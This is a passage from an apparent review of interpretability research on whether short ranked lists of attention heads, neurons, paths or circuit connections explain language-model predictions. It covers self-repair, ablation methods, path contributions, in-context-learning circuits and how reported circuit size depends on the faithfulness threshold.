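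Because of self-repair, these removals had only 42% to 50% of the effect that the contributions predicted. Contribution was still a useful guide to the effect of removing a single component, with a correlation of 0.60. Removing a component that supplied less than 5% of the push toward a token hurt the prediction by about a third of a nat, compared with about 0.8 nats for components that supplied 5% to 15% and more than two for those above 15%. Ranking by signed contribution also picked out components that mattered for the target token. Removing the top 64 by signed contribution lowered the target's logit by 5.5 times the average change in other logits, compared with 3.2 times for the top 64 by absolute size.

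The keep-only test gave a different list. It sets everything else at that position to zero and has the kept components recompute their outputs. The search for a working set starts with the components whose removal makes the answer wrong. If the model doesn't produce the right token, the procedure finds the kept component that has lost the most output and restores the components that feed it. Once the model produces the right token, the procedure discards every component that the set doesn't need. The median set has eight components.

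These are usually not the eight at the top of the ranking, since keeping the eight highest contributors reproduced the answer on only 7% of predictions. For a typical prediction, a top-8 list correctly identifies the components that contributed most to the answer, but those eight can't produce it on their own.

Top-k summaries fail mainly because the high contributors depend on components that the list leaves out. When Oskin removed a neuron's eight strongest sources, its activation fell to 34% of its normal value, while removing eight random upstream components left it unchanged. Tracing inputs back from the 53 components, and keeping enough sources to cover 90% of each neuron's drive, gives a median of 736 components, or 1.6% of the model.

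One traced prediction shows such a chain. After a passage ending "When everything is going well then you just", the model predicts "have". An attention channel in layer 1 feeds a neuron in layer 10, which feeds a neuron in layer 11 that promotes "have" more than any other token. Removing the layer 1 channel changes the prediction, although "have" isn't among the thousand tokens that the channel's own vector promotes most. Someone who labelled components by the tokens they promote would have little reason to connect this channel with the prediction.

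The eight components are also not unique. When Oskin started the search from a random set instead, it succeeded on 85% of predictions rather than 89%. The sets found by the two searches had a Jaccard overlap of 0.31, which is about the overlap between two sets of eight that share four members. On a fifth of predictions, they had no component in common. "These eight components are enough" is therefore a safer claim than "these eight components produced the answer".

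The gap between the two kinds of list also appears in models that Oskin didn't train:

| Model | Components for 90% of net | For 90% of absolute total | Smallest sufficient set found | Success of a top-k list of that size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oskin's main model | 53 | 23,971 | 8 | 7% |
| GPT-2 124M | 81 | 21,390 | 6 | 1% |
| OPT 125M | 31 | 3,291 | 16 | 7% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 162 | 122,212 | 4 | 8% |
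| Mistral 7B | 330 | 194,783 | 2 | 21% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 191 | 210,394 | 2 | 22% |

The median set contains only two components out of hundreds of thousands, but the search doesn't always find a set. On Qwen2.5 7B it succeeded for 32 of the 60 predictions sampled, and the median covers only those 32. The other 28 may well need more components.

### What the small sets don't establish

The sufficient sets apply to one token position. Everything at earlier positions runs normally, so an attention channel in the set can copy information that thousands of other components helped to build. Only eight components need to be active at this position, which is a much weaker claim than that eight components compute the prediction.

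The search also uses the known answer, checking at every step whether that token has come back, so it shows that a small set exists but can't predict one in advance. It may also miss smaller sets, so each size is an upper bound.

Zeroing everything else makes the test easier in one respect, because it also removes the components that counted against the answer. Oskin excluded the 12% of predictions for which the token's embedding alone produced the right token. The choice of reference value made a large difference when Oskin kept the components that the accounting had identified, rather than the sets that the search had built. The answer stayed the same on 33% of predictions with the other components set to zero, 5% with them set to their averages and 3% with them set to values from another input.

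Oskin also tested the small sets by replacing the missing components with a fixed linear estimate of what each layer normally adds. A simpler version of the search then found a median of 18 components, compared with 16 when the missing components were set to zero. This suggests that small sets don't depend entirely on zeroing. However, the linear estimate alone produced the right token on a quarter of predictions, and Oskin again left those out.

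Direct contributions have their own bias, which favors late layers. A component gets credit only for what it writes directly to the output, so one that acts entirely through later components gets none, however much the answer depends on it. In the main model, the later half of the layers received about twice as much credit as the earlier half, but removing the top 16 components from each half changed almost the same share of predictions (32% and 29%).

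A list that explains the winning token's logit may also fail to explain why that token won. Oskin compared pairs of positions that had the same last four tokens but led to different confident predictions. The losing token received 63% to 84% of the winner's net contribution, depending on the model. Most of the contribution that the list accounts for therefore does not distinguish the winner from the loser. An explanation of the choice between two tokens has to account for the difference between their logits.

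### Following whole paths

One way to credit components that act through others is to score the entire route from input to output. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* does this by comparing the input with a baseline, such as a black image. The method moves from the baseline to the real input in small steps, with α running from 0 to 1. At each step it works out how much the change in one input unit alters a neuron in the next layer, how much that alters a neuron in the layer after, and so on to the output. The contribution of a path through units $i_0, i_1, \dots, i_L$ is

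$$C_{i_0, \dots, i_L} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial A^L_{i_L}}{\partial A^{L-1}_{i_{L-1}}} \cdots \frac{\partial A^1_{i_1}}{\partial A^0_{i_0}} \, \frac{\partial A^0_{i_0}}{\partial \alpha} \, d\alpha$$

where $A^l_{i_l}$ is the activation of unit $i_l$ in layer l. By the chain rule, the contributions of all paths add up to the difference between the output on the real input and the output on the baseline. Adding up only the paths through one neuron gives that neuron's contribution, and the same works for a connection or a larger group. Totals for paths, connections and neurons can therefore be compared on one scale.

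The paper illustrates the method with a small network that computes $d = a + b - ab$. Inputs a and b each have a direct path to d, and each has a second path through a neuron c, which computes their product. If the inputs can be 0 or 2, d is 2 when exactly one of them is on and 0 otherwise. With both on, and zero as the baseline, the formula gives:

| Path | Contribution | Effect of removing only this path | Effect of keeping only this path |
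|---|---|---|---|
| a to d | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| b to d | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| a through c to d | −2 | −4 | 0 |
| b through c to d | −2 | −4 | 0 |
| Total | 0 | −4 | 4 |

The contributions add up to the true output of 0. Removal counts the product twice, because cutting either path through c eliminates all of it. Keeping one path at a time never forms the product. In the table, each input's two paths add up to zero, so a top-k list of inputs would be empty, even though switching off either input changes the output from 0 to 2.

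Similar cancellation occurs in a trained network that recognises handwritten digits. One first-layer neuron is active on images of a 3 but adds almost nothing to the score for "3". Many of its 16,384 downstream paths make substantial contributions, but the positive and negative ones nearly cancel. Across the first layer, the ratio of absolute to net contributions is about three times as large when calculated over paths as when calculated over connections to the next layer. Networks trained from three random starting points gave nearly the same result.

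How concentrated the computation looks also depends on whether one compares shares or numbers. With 784 inputs and 128 neurons per layer, the shares that account for half of a three-layer network's output translate roughly as follows:

| Unit | Number available | Share for half the output | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in one layer | 128 | close to 10% | 13 |
| Connections between two hidden layers | 16,384 | about 1% | 160 |
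| Complete paths to one output | 1.6 billion | under 0.1% | up to 1.6 million |

The paper concludes that the computation is much sparser at the level of paths, which is true by share. But the last column, which gives the number a reader of the explanation has to get through, shows the opposite. The coverage figures also divide by the net output change, as Oskin's count of 53 does, so they can look good even when the list omits large terms that cancel.

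Path contributions match the effects of interventions fairly well. For the digit network's weakly contributing neuron, switching whole groups of paths to their baseline values changed the output by close to the sum of their contributions. Changing the baseline from a black image to a grey, white or average one altered some details, but the lists of strongest paths generally still overlapped by more than 80%.

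The main obstacle is scale. The search for the strongest paths worked on a 12-layer network with 128 neurons per layer, but the table of derivatives between just two layers of GPT-2 small would take 2.5 terabytes. The paper studies pairs of attention heads in a vision transformer but has no results for language models.

### Is the cancelled mass upkeep or computation?

Oskin and *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* both find large contributions that nearly cancel, but they disagree about what these mean. Oskin interprets them as maintaining the residual stream, so an explanation of the answer can omit them and lose little. The path study treats cancellation as part of how a network computes. If it is, a list of the strongest positive terms omits half of the mechanism.

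Oskin's first piece of evidence is that much of what a layer adds is predictable. In the main model, a fixed linear function of a layer's input accounts for 74% of the layer's update by length, whatever token comes next. The figure is about 55% by squared length, which is closer to the usual measure of variance explained. Replacing one layer's output with the linear prediction left the answer unchanged on 92% of predictions. This makes the upkeep reading plausible, but a layer's predictable output could still be useful.

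The pairs of positions with different winners provide more direct evidence. The negative contributions to the losing token didn't stand out, though they should have if the network rejected that token by suppressing it. In the main model, the ratio of negative to positive contributions was 0.96 for the losing token and 0.97 for another plausible token that was never in close competition. Covering 90% of the negative mass took 26% of the model's components, both before and after Oskin shuffled the signs at random. Removing the eight strongest suppressors raised the losing token's logit by only 0.3 nats.

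*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026), a companion paper, suggests where so much untargeted mass might come from. It measured the angle between what each layer writes and the final prediction in models of the same design. Attention wrote at 75 to 96 degrees to the prediction at every layer, so little of its output pointed toward the answer. Rotating the vectors that attention copies by 10 degrees toward the output direction did 64 times as much damage as a random rotation of the same size. The extra damage nearly disappeared when attention no longer mixed information across positions. Keeping intermediate work away from the output direction therefore seems to serve a purpose. Writes at nearly right angles still have small positive or negative components along that direction, and tens of thousands of these could produce large totals that mostly cancel.

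*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) describes an older example of upkeep. In a four-layer model, six heads in the third layer erase about 90% of what one first-layer head wrote, after the model has used it. A contribution list can still rank the first-layer head highly. On the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", that head appeared to favour "bottom" over "top". But its apparent contribution stayed the same when it was fed unrelated text, so it couldn't have been using the prompt to choose the word. A top-k list containing this head would be arithmetically correct but would still misrepresent how the model made the prediction.

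Contribution lists can be too long for related reasons. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) studies transformers that find formulas to fit data. It reports that circuits built from direct contributions were consistently larger than those built by replacing activations and measuring the effect. It also calls the cut-off for such lists arbitrary, because another threshold could give a circuit of a very different size.

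The best evidence that cancellation is part of the computation comes from the path study's model of the mouse retina. Its inhibitory paths became active just as its excitatory paths peaked, which suggests that the inhibitory paths sharpen the timing of the cell's response. Cancellation is certainly part of the computation in the small network that computes $a + b - ab$, because without the negative paths the network would give the wrong answer whenever both inputs are on.

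These findings are compatible because the two studies looked for cancellation in different places. Oskin's tests are good evidence that cancellation at a language model's final output isn't targeted suppression of rival tokens. They provide much less evidence about cancellation inside the network, which Oskin found to be far stronger. About a dozen upstream components account for 90% of a neuron's net input, but it takes many thousands, roughly 1,000 times as many, to account for 90% of the total absolute input. Some of those opposing inputs may determine whether the neuron fires at all. The path method could test this. Lu and colleagues have used an equivalent measure to trace how information travels through language models, but according to the path study, they have not used it to measure how much cancels at different levels of detail.

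An experiment could settle the question by freezing the cancelling terms at their average values throughout the network and then varying the input. If the terms are upkeep, the model should still answer correctly, including on pairs of similar inputs with different correct answers. If they are part of the computation, it should fail on the inputs where they would have changed. In the small network, c averages 1 over the four input combinations, and freezing it there makes the output 3 instead of the correct 0 when both inputs are on. Oskin's replacement test was similar, but it changed one layer at a time, at one position.

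A check that takes less computation is to see which contributions change when the task is removed from the prompt. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, did this for GPT-2 small on the task of working out who received the drink. They traced signed credit backward through the network and set a minimum size for the denominators so that near-cancellation couldn't inflate the shares without limit. On matched control prompts, known circuit members in layers 2 to 6 appeared among the important sources 30 to 70 percentage points less often. Components in layer 0 received high credit with or without the task, much as a constant offset would. The same comparison, applied to the cancelled mass, would separate terms that change with the task from terms that are present regardless, although a term that changes could still have no effect on the answer.

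## Removing attention heads singly and in groups

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed attention heads from an English-to-French translation model. Of the 96 heads that process the source sentence, only eight significantly changed translation quality when removed alone, and removing four of those eight improved it. They then removed heads cumulatively, starting with the least important, and could remove about 20% of the translation model's heads, or 40% of BERT's, before performance fell sharply. The translation model therefore needed most of its heads, even though most were dispensable individually.

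Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, went much further, pruning 38 of the 48 encoder heads in an English-to-Russian model with a loss of only 0.15 points of BLEU, the standard score for translation quality. The heads that lasted longest had recognisable functions, such as attending to the next word or linking a verb to its subject. But the encoder was still being trained during pruning, so the remaining heads could learn to do what the removed ones had done. Ten heads are evidently enough after this training, but the other 38 may still have contributed to the original model's translations.

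### Attention weights as a guide to effects

Ranking by attention weight takes less computation, because the model computes the weights anyway. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested such rankings on text classifiers built from recurrent networks, an older design that processes words in sequence. They ranked the words of each text by attention weight, and again by how much the prediction changed when they deleted the word. On film reviews, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones) averaged about 0.3. When the task was to tell hockey posts from baseball posts, it was 0.05 for one class and 0.14 for the other. They could also often move the attention to different words without changing the output. In one negative review, they moved the weight from "waste" to "was" and the prediction stayed the same.

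Part of the problem was probably that a recurrent network mixes information between words before the attention step, so the weight on a position also applies to information from other words. In simpler classifiers without this mixing, attention agreed much better with a gradient-based measure of importance. On film reviews, τ was about 0.65, compared with 0.37 for the recurrent network. Transformers mix information between positions at every layer, so they have the same problem.

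Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, changed the attention weights of trained classifiers and concluded that attention "noisily predicts" importance but is not a fail-safe indicator. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposed using the length of the weighted vector instead of the weight alone. This accounts for the size of the vector that the weight multiplies, but not for what later layers do with the result.

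The measured effect of removing a head can depend on how it is removed. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) found that two ways of zeroing heads in GPT-2 small gave almost uncorrelated effects on a copying task (r = 0.057), and their top-five lists had no heads in common. The corrected version zeroes a head before the projection that mixes the heads' outputs, which the naive version doesn't do. With the corrected version, the ranking was very stable on new data, and the top five heads had larger effects than random heads or heads from the same layers. It was less clear whether those five were specific to the copying task.

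### Self-repair

The bigger change since 2019 came from studying how the rest of the network responds to a removal. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed whole attention layers from a 7-billion-parameter model while it completed factual statements. After a removal, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. Late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the leading token's logit (its score before conversion to a probability), also lowered it less. When the removed layer was near the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Wang and colleagues had suggested that such backups came from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, but McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without it.

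Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, showed that the same thing happens with single heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{contribution}$$

where the second term is the change in the removed head's own contribution. If a head contributes 0.5 nats and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

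Rushing and Nanda found that the share of a head's contribution that the network repaired after removal varied widely between heads, and between tokens for the same head. Sometimes the repair overshot, so that removing a helpful head improved the prediction. Uneven repair can change how heads rank, whereas repairing the same share of every head's contribution would keep the ranking the same. Suppose head A contributes 0.5 nats and the network repairs 0.4 of that, while head B contributes 0.3 and gets no repair. A ranking by removal puts B first, although A contributes more on a normal run.

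Rushing and Nanda think circuit searches can often work despite this, because they are only meant to identify which heads are important. If a few heads matter far more than the rest, their effects will stand out even when heavily reduced. This defence is reasonable when importance is that uneven, but it fails when many heads each have a small effect.

Some of the self-repair comes from the model's final rescaling. Removing a head usually shrinks the residual stream, so the rescaling enlarges everything that remains. A rough estimate is that this offsets about 30% of the head's contribution. Self-repair also comes from erasure. A later component normally subtracts part of what the head added, so removing the head removes the subtraction too. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in GPT-2 small's name task to the two Negative Name Mover heads.

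Other heads act more like backups, which is partly why removing the Name Movers does so little damage. When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removed the three main Name Movers together with eight known backup heads, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the individual effects. To find such heads, they score each candidate u by how much its effect grows once a chosen set S has gone:

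$$\text{growth}_u = \mathcal{E}(u \mid S \text{ removed}) - \mathcal{E}(u \mid S \text{ present})$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ measures how far removing u shifts the output distribution. This score ranks a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for ranking by single removals and 50% for guessing. The method takes only two runs per candidate plus two shared ones, but it needs S as an input, so it can only extend an existing list.

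Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that backups switch on. They argue that the components that appear to compensate were opposing the removed signal all along, and that removal merely releases them. To test this, they changed the signal by degrees in four models that judge whether a statement is true. On their scale, +1 is the normal activation, −1 is the activation on the matching statement with the opposite answer, and 0 is halfway between. A dormant backup should stay flat until the signal has fallen below some level and then rise. A standing counterweight should change in a straight line:

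$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is the position on the scale, $E_r$ is what component r contributes to the verdict, and $\gamma_r$ is negative for a counterweight. Of 81 downstream components, 68 responded reliably to the signal, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three points on the scale predicted other points fairly well.

A top-k summary can accurately leave out a dormant backup, because it contributes nothing on a normal run. A counterweight contributes on every run, so a list of the strongest positive terms omits a component that was active. Both kinds of component probably exist. Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose weights write words related to truth or falsity, so the proportions they found may not hold elsewhere. In GPT-2 small's name task, seven of the ten heads they could test behaved as counterweights, but *Copy Suppression*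 found that the backup heads in that task repair by a different mechanism from the Negative Name Movers.

Components also often oppose each other when none have been removed. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. GPT-2 was one of the two exceptions, so this reversal can't explain GPT-2's self-repair.

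### A circuit for learning labels from examples

The most detailed study of a function spread over many heads is *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, by Andrew Gao and William Gao. They gave language models a list of sentences with made-up labels, followed by an unlabelled sentence, the query, which the model had to label. For example, "The soup was cold and the waiter rude" might be labelled "bar", and a sentence about a gorgeous evening with friends "foo". Training could not have taught the model what "foo" means here, so it must work out the rule from the examples. The main model is Qwen3-4B, which has 1,152 heads, and Gao and Gao repeated much of the work on SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B.

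They built pairs of prompts that match token for token except for one change. One pair differs in the class of a single example sentence, another differs in the query, and a third has the two labels swapped throughout. Copying an activation from one prompt into the other shows how much of the difference between the answers passes through that activation. As a control, they replaced an example sentence with another of the same class and length, and the answer hardly changed.

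The heads fall into four main roles:

- **Writers**, about 20 heads in the middle layers, copy the class of each example sentence to the position of its label.
- **Readers**, about 90 heads in the upper layers, attend from the end of the prompt to labels whose class matches the query, and copy those labels.
- **Copiers**, in the last six layers, turn much of what the readers collected into logits.
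- **Brakes**, 24 heads, write against the most recent label. The readers favour recent examples, and the brakes offset this.

Attention weights identify the readers quite well but are a poor measure of how much each one matters. The sharpest readers put 60% to 80% of their attention on matching labels, yet removing any one reader raises the loss by at most 0.09 nats. One head in layer 19 puts 89% of its attention on the labels, and removing it raises the loss by only 0.015 nats. Dozens of other heads attend to labels in much the same way whether the labels are ordinary words or arbitrary symbols, but they matter only when the labels are words.

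### Why one head can't produce the answer

Gao and Gao explain the large number of readers with a bound on how much one head can write. Suppose head i puts a share $m_i$ of its attention on the matching labels, and that the vectors it copies from them would change by $\Delta v$ if the two labels were exchanged. The head multiplies this difference by a fixed matrix $W_i$ and writes the result to the residual stream. Its direct contribution to the margin is the dot product of that result with w, the direction that separates the two labels' logits, divided by $\rho$, the size of the final residual stream. A dot product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, so

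$$\text{contribution}_i \le \frac{m_i \, \lVert W_i \Delta v \rVert \, \lVert w \rVert}{\rho}$$

If no head can contribute more than β, a margin M made up of direct contributions from heads needs at least M/β heads. In Qwen, no head contributed more than 0.2 nats, so a margin of 1.3 nats needs at least seven (1.3/0.2 = 6.5). The minimum for a 1.3-nat change between two paired prompts is only four, because one head's contribution can change by 0.4 nats, from +0.2 to −0.2.

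The effect is actually spread much more widely across heads. Forty-six heads account for 80% of the change when the query changes class. The top 14 average about 0.05 nats each, and the other 32 average only about 0.01.

How much a single head contributes depends on the model. In a tiny transformer that Gao and Gao trained from scratch on a version of the task, one or two reader heads were enough for a margin near 10 nats. In the Qwen3 family, the largest reader's effect fell from 22% of the margin at 0.6 billion parameters to 15% at 8 billion, so single-head lists may get worse as models grow.

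The bound also covers only direct contributions, so it doesn't rule out a head that writes almost nothing to the logits but controls many other heads. Evidence against such a head has to come from removing heads.

### Small effects alone, large effects together

Gao and Gao switched heads off by replacing their outputs with averages over the prompts. They selected groups on one set of prompts, tested them on a fresh set, and compared them with random heads from the same layers:

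| Model | Heads removed together | Change in margin (nats) | Same number of random heads | Largest single-head effect in that direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 20 readers | −0.74 | +0.02 | −0.09 |
| Qwen3-4B | 24 brakes | +1.39 | +0.22 | +0.13 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20 readers | −0.56 | 0.00 | −0.09 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 24 brakes | +1.90 | +0.12 | +0.12 |

Removing any single head in Qwen worsened performance by at most 0.14 nats. The head with the largest effect was one of two that compute the query's class, not a reader.

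Llama is the clearest case of heads that look unimportant when removed singly but have a large effect when removed together. Gao and Gao removed each of the 288 heads in layers 16 to 27 one at a time. No removal moved the margin by more than 0.12 nats, and 271 of them moved it by 0.03 or less. But removing the 24 top-ranked brakes together raised the margin by 1.90 nats (95% interval 1.12 to 2.67), which multiplies the odds of the correct label by almost seven. At least seven of those 24 heads must have had single effects of 0.03 or less. With six examples in the prompt instead of twelve, the brakes' joint effect fell to 0.57 nats, and the readers' joint effect was no longer detectable.

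Removing heads singly did identify the right ones, since Gao and Gao used those results to choose the 24. A ranking of single effects can therefore be informative even when every effect in it looks negligible. It would be a mistake to cut the list after a few heads, or to treat the small effects as noise without testing the heads as a group.

The effects of removing heads one at a time can also cancel when added up. In layers 22 and 23 of Qwen, removing together all the heads that Gao and Gao hadn't yet assigned a role lowered the margin by 0.36 nats on prompts with rare-word labels. The effects of removing the same heads one at a time added up to a drop of only 0.01 nats. Some heads had seemed harmful because removing each one alone raised the margin, by 0.28 nats in total, but that gain disappeared when the others were removed too.

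None of this shows that every reader is always redundant. Gao and Gao did not test whether a head becomes necessary after others are removed, which is the kind of dependence Gong and colleagues' score detects.

### Can a few strong readers replace the rest?

If the model needs many readers only because each one writes too little, amplifying a few should make up for losing the others. Gao and Gao tried this with three readers in Qwen. Doubling their output raised the margin by 0.40 nats with rare-word labels and 0.25 with symbols, compared with 0.04 or less for three random heads. Then they removed the other seventeen:

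| Intervention | Rare-word labels | Symbol labels |
|---|---|---|
| Remove seventeen readers | −0.89 | −0.50 |
| Also multiply the other three by four | −0.46 | −0.44 |

Amplifying the three heads recovered about half of the loss with rare words and very little with symbols. Multiplying them by eight made things worse. Gao and Gao conclude that the other seventeen heads carry information that these three lack. This weakens their claim that limited output alone explains why there are so many readers, and it means that a top-3 list is not just a scaled-down version of the full set.

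The results only weakly supported the bound's prediction. Removing the seven copier heads with the largest direct contributions should have reduced the margin of 0.68 nats by 0.3 to 0.5 nats. The measured reduction was 0.16 nats, and the uncertainty interval included zero.

### Keeping only the named heads

Gao and Gao also ran keep-only tests, in which they kept the named heads and the late feed-forward blocks and replaced the outputs of all other heads at the end of the prompt. The model ran normally at all earlier positions, so the tests cover how it retrieves a label but not how it stores the examples.

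The first list had 67 heads, about 6% of the model's heads. Setting the other heads' outputs to their averages over ordinary text eliminated the whole margin. The same happened when a random set of 67 heads was kept instead, and keeping no heads gave about the same result. The averages were so unlike the heads' normal outputs in this task that a good list would score no better than a bad one.

Gao and Gao then added twelve heads to the list, making 79, and replaced the outputs of all other heads with outputs from similar prompts that had the same pair of labels. When each replacement came from another such prompt, the 79 heads kept 59% of the margin for rare-word labels and 49% for symbols. When the replacements were averages over such prompts, they kept 77% and 60%. Random sets of heads kept far less of it.

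Even small errors in choosing the replacement changed the result. In an earlier version of the test, the other prompt was often the same list of sentences with a different pair of labels, so the supposedly removed heads still carried useful information. In that version, the 79-head list was 0.49 nats above the full model on symbol labels. After the correction, it was 0.28 nats below.

Ordinary words as labels brought in another 110 heads, for a total of 189, or 16% of the model. With outputs taken from other prompts, the margins with these heads alone were:

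| Labels | Full model | 79 heads | 189 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols | 0.55 | 0.27 | 1.44 |
| Rare words | 1.14 | 0.67 | 2.40 |

The 189 heads outperform the full model because many of the omitted heads suppress the right label. Gao and Gao consider the circuit complete in the upper layers, where the retrieval takes place. But the longer list does worse on Wang and colleagues' measure of faithfulness, which compares the circuit's margin with the full model's. Its margins differ from the full model's by 0.89 and 1.26 nats, while those of the 79-head list differ by 0.28 and 0.47. The longer list is a good account of what can produce the right label, but it leaves out much of what normally suppresses it.

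### Functions that sit in a few parts

Other functions in the same model are much more concentrated. Qwen's heads share keys and values in groups of four. When Gao and Gao swapped the two labels throughout a prompt, three of the 72 groups in layers 21 to 29 accounted for about half of the effect on the answer, and one accounted for a quarter. Random sets of the same size accounted for almost none of it. A top-3 list therefore fairly summarizes where the model reads a label's identity, although no such list exists for how it produces the answer.

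The two heads that work out the query's class are another example. Copying just their outputs from a prompt with a query of the other class moved the margin by 0.53 nats, 40% of the full change. Doing the same with random pairs of heads moved it by less than 0.05. Removing the two heads singly, by replacing each one's output with its average, lowered the margin by 0.14 and 0.12. These two reductions add up to 0.26, about half the effect of the swap. This fits with the average output being neutral between the two classes, which should put it about halfway to the output for the other class. Single removals can therefore understate a head's importance simply because they change its output less than a swap does.

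How concentrated a function is also depends on the model. SmolLM3 and Llama spread query classification over many more heads than Qwen does. In the study by Ahmad and colleagues, one neuron in Llama-3-8B accounted for 53% of the true-or-false verdict, and pairs of neurons accounted for slightly more than half in the other three models. Gao and Gao suggest stating, for each step of a mechanism, whether it depends on a few parts or on the combined contributions of many.

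Some recent studies of attention heads also support short lists. In *Representations in Motion* (2026), most heads had little or no effect on the answer when patched singly. Patching a handful of the top-ranked heads together recovered most of the behavioural effect, while patching the same number of random heads had almost no effect.

In *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction*, Stöhr, Kniesel and Ropinski (2026) studied how three vision-language models answer questions such as whether one object is left or right of another. They used pairs of images with the objects' positions swapped, and measured how well inserting each head's output from one image restored that image's answer while the model processed the other. They then tested the top-ranked heads as a group, by removing them and by keeping only them. About 1% of the heads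 in the language part of each model drove the answers. Amplifying the selected heads' signals improved accuracy by 1.4 to 7.9 percentage points on average, depending on the model, without hurting general question answering.

Single heads mattered less in models with more heads. The best head in Gemma3, which has 272 heads in its language part, could restore the original answer completely. The best head in Ministral3, which has 832, restored 32% of the difference, and the best in InternVL3.5, which has 1,152, restored 26%. The three models differ in other ways too, but a top-1 summary that works for Gemma3 would leave out most of the effect in the other two.

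## Keeping only the listed parts and switching off the rest

Automated circuit discovery uses keep-only tests both to build a list and to check it. It starts with pairs of prompts that differ only in a detail that changes the answer, such as which of two names appears twice. A program runs the model on both prompts and scores every connection from one component to a later one that reads its output. It keeps the n highest-scoring connections at their values from the normal prompt and gives all the others their values from the altered prompt. Repeating this with larger n gives a curve of faithfulness against n. The reported circuit size is the smallest n at which faithfulness reaches a chosen threshold, often 85%.

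Measuring each connection's effect directly would take a separate run of the model, so programs usually estimate it. A widely used method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), gives the connection from component u to component v the score

$$s(u \to v) = (z_u - z_u')^\top \; \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \nabla_{x_v} Y\!\left(z_u' + \tfrac{j}{m}(z_u - z_u')\right)$$

Here $z_u$ is u's output on the normal prompt, $z_u'$ is its output on the altered one, $x_v$ is the input to v, and Y is the quantity being explained, such as the margin. The first factor is how much u's output differs between the prompts. The second is how strongly Y responds to a change in v's input, averaged over m steps from the altered value to the normal one. A gradient taken only at the normal prompt can be close to zero because the response has levelled off there, and averaging reduces that error.

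Faithfulness places the result on a scale from the altered prompt (0%) to the normal one (100%). If C is the set of connections kept,

$$F(C) = \frac{Y(C \text{ only}) - Y(\text{altered})}{Y(\text{normal}) - Y(\text{altered})}$$

### Circuit size depends on the bar

Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, used such curves to compare two versions of GPT-2 small. Both continued training on the same billion tokens, but one also had to predict well when an attack slightly disturbed its token vectors. Both still pick the right name on more than 99% of prompts in the task of working out who received the drink. The model has 32,491 connections, and these are the faithfulness scores with 128 or more of them kept:

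| Connections kept | Standard model | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 13% | −9% |
| 256 | 32% | 20% |
| 512 | 73% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 87% | 91% |
| 2,000 | 89% | 97% |
| 4,000 | 90% | 92% |
| 8,000 | 91% | 98% |
| 16,000 | 98% | 99% |

At a threshold of 95%, the standard model needs 16,000 connections and the adversarially trained one needs 2,000. At 90%, they need 4,000 and 1,000. At 85%, both need 1,000. At 70%, the standard model needs 512 and the adversarially trained one still needs 1,000. Someone who reported only one threshold could truthfully say that either model had the smaller circuit, or that the two were the same size.

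The largest ratios come from the flat part of the standard model's curve. Going from 1,000 connections to 8,000 adds only four points, so raising the bar from 86% to 90% increases the circuit from 1,000 connections to 4,000. The circuit sizes are also imprecise, because Elimadi took no measurements between 8,000 and 16,000 connections, where the standard model crosses 95%. Still, the advantage of adversarial training at high bars is probably real. It appeared in all four adversarially trained models that passed a robustness check, and in a pair of models trained on a different text dataset.

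Keeping more connections can also make a circuit worse. The adversarially trained model drops from 97% to 92% when the list grows from 2,000 to 4,000 connections, but the size reported for reaching 95% doesn't show this. With 32 connections, the standard model scores −108%, which is worse than keeping none. Elimadi suggests that this happens because the ranking uses the absolute size of each score, so it includes connections that work against the answer.

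Elimadi's altered prompts swap the two names, which should roughly reverse the margin. A score of 50% would then mean that the circuit favours neither name, a result that scores zero in Wang and colleagues' test. A score of 85% would mean that the circuit produces about 70% of the full margin. With 256 connections and a score of 32%, the standard model would still favour the wrong name.

The bar also affects comparisons between tasks. When the standard model has to continue a range of years with a later year, 256 connections are enough for 92%, but the model first reaches 95% at 8,000. At a bar of 90%, choosing the right name therefore seems to need about 16 times as many connections as choosing a later year, but at 95% it needs only twice as many.

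A ranked list may be a poor way to choose a circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compares EAP-IG rankings with ACDC, a greedy search that drops a connection only if the model's output hardly changes. The task was to copy a word from earlier in a sequence of random words. In models with more than 160 million parameters, the top-ranked connections recovered 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79% to 99%. EAP-IG scores each connection separately, so the top-ranked ones may not form a path from input to output. A low score for a top-k list can therefore reflect how the list was chosen, and a search may still find a small circuit.

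### Breaking a behaviour and reproducing it

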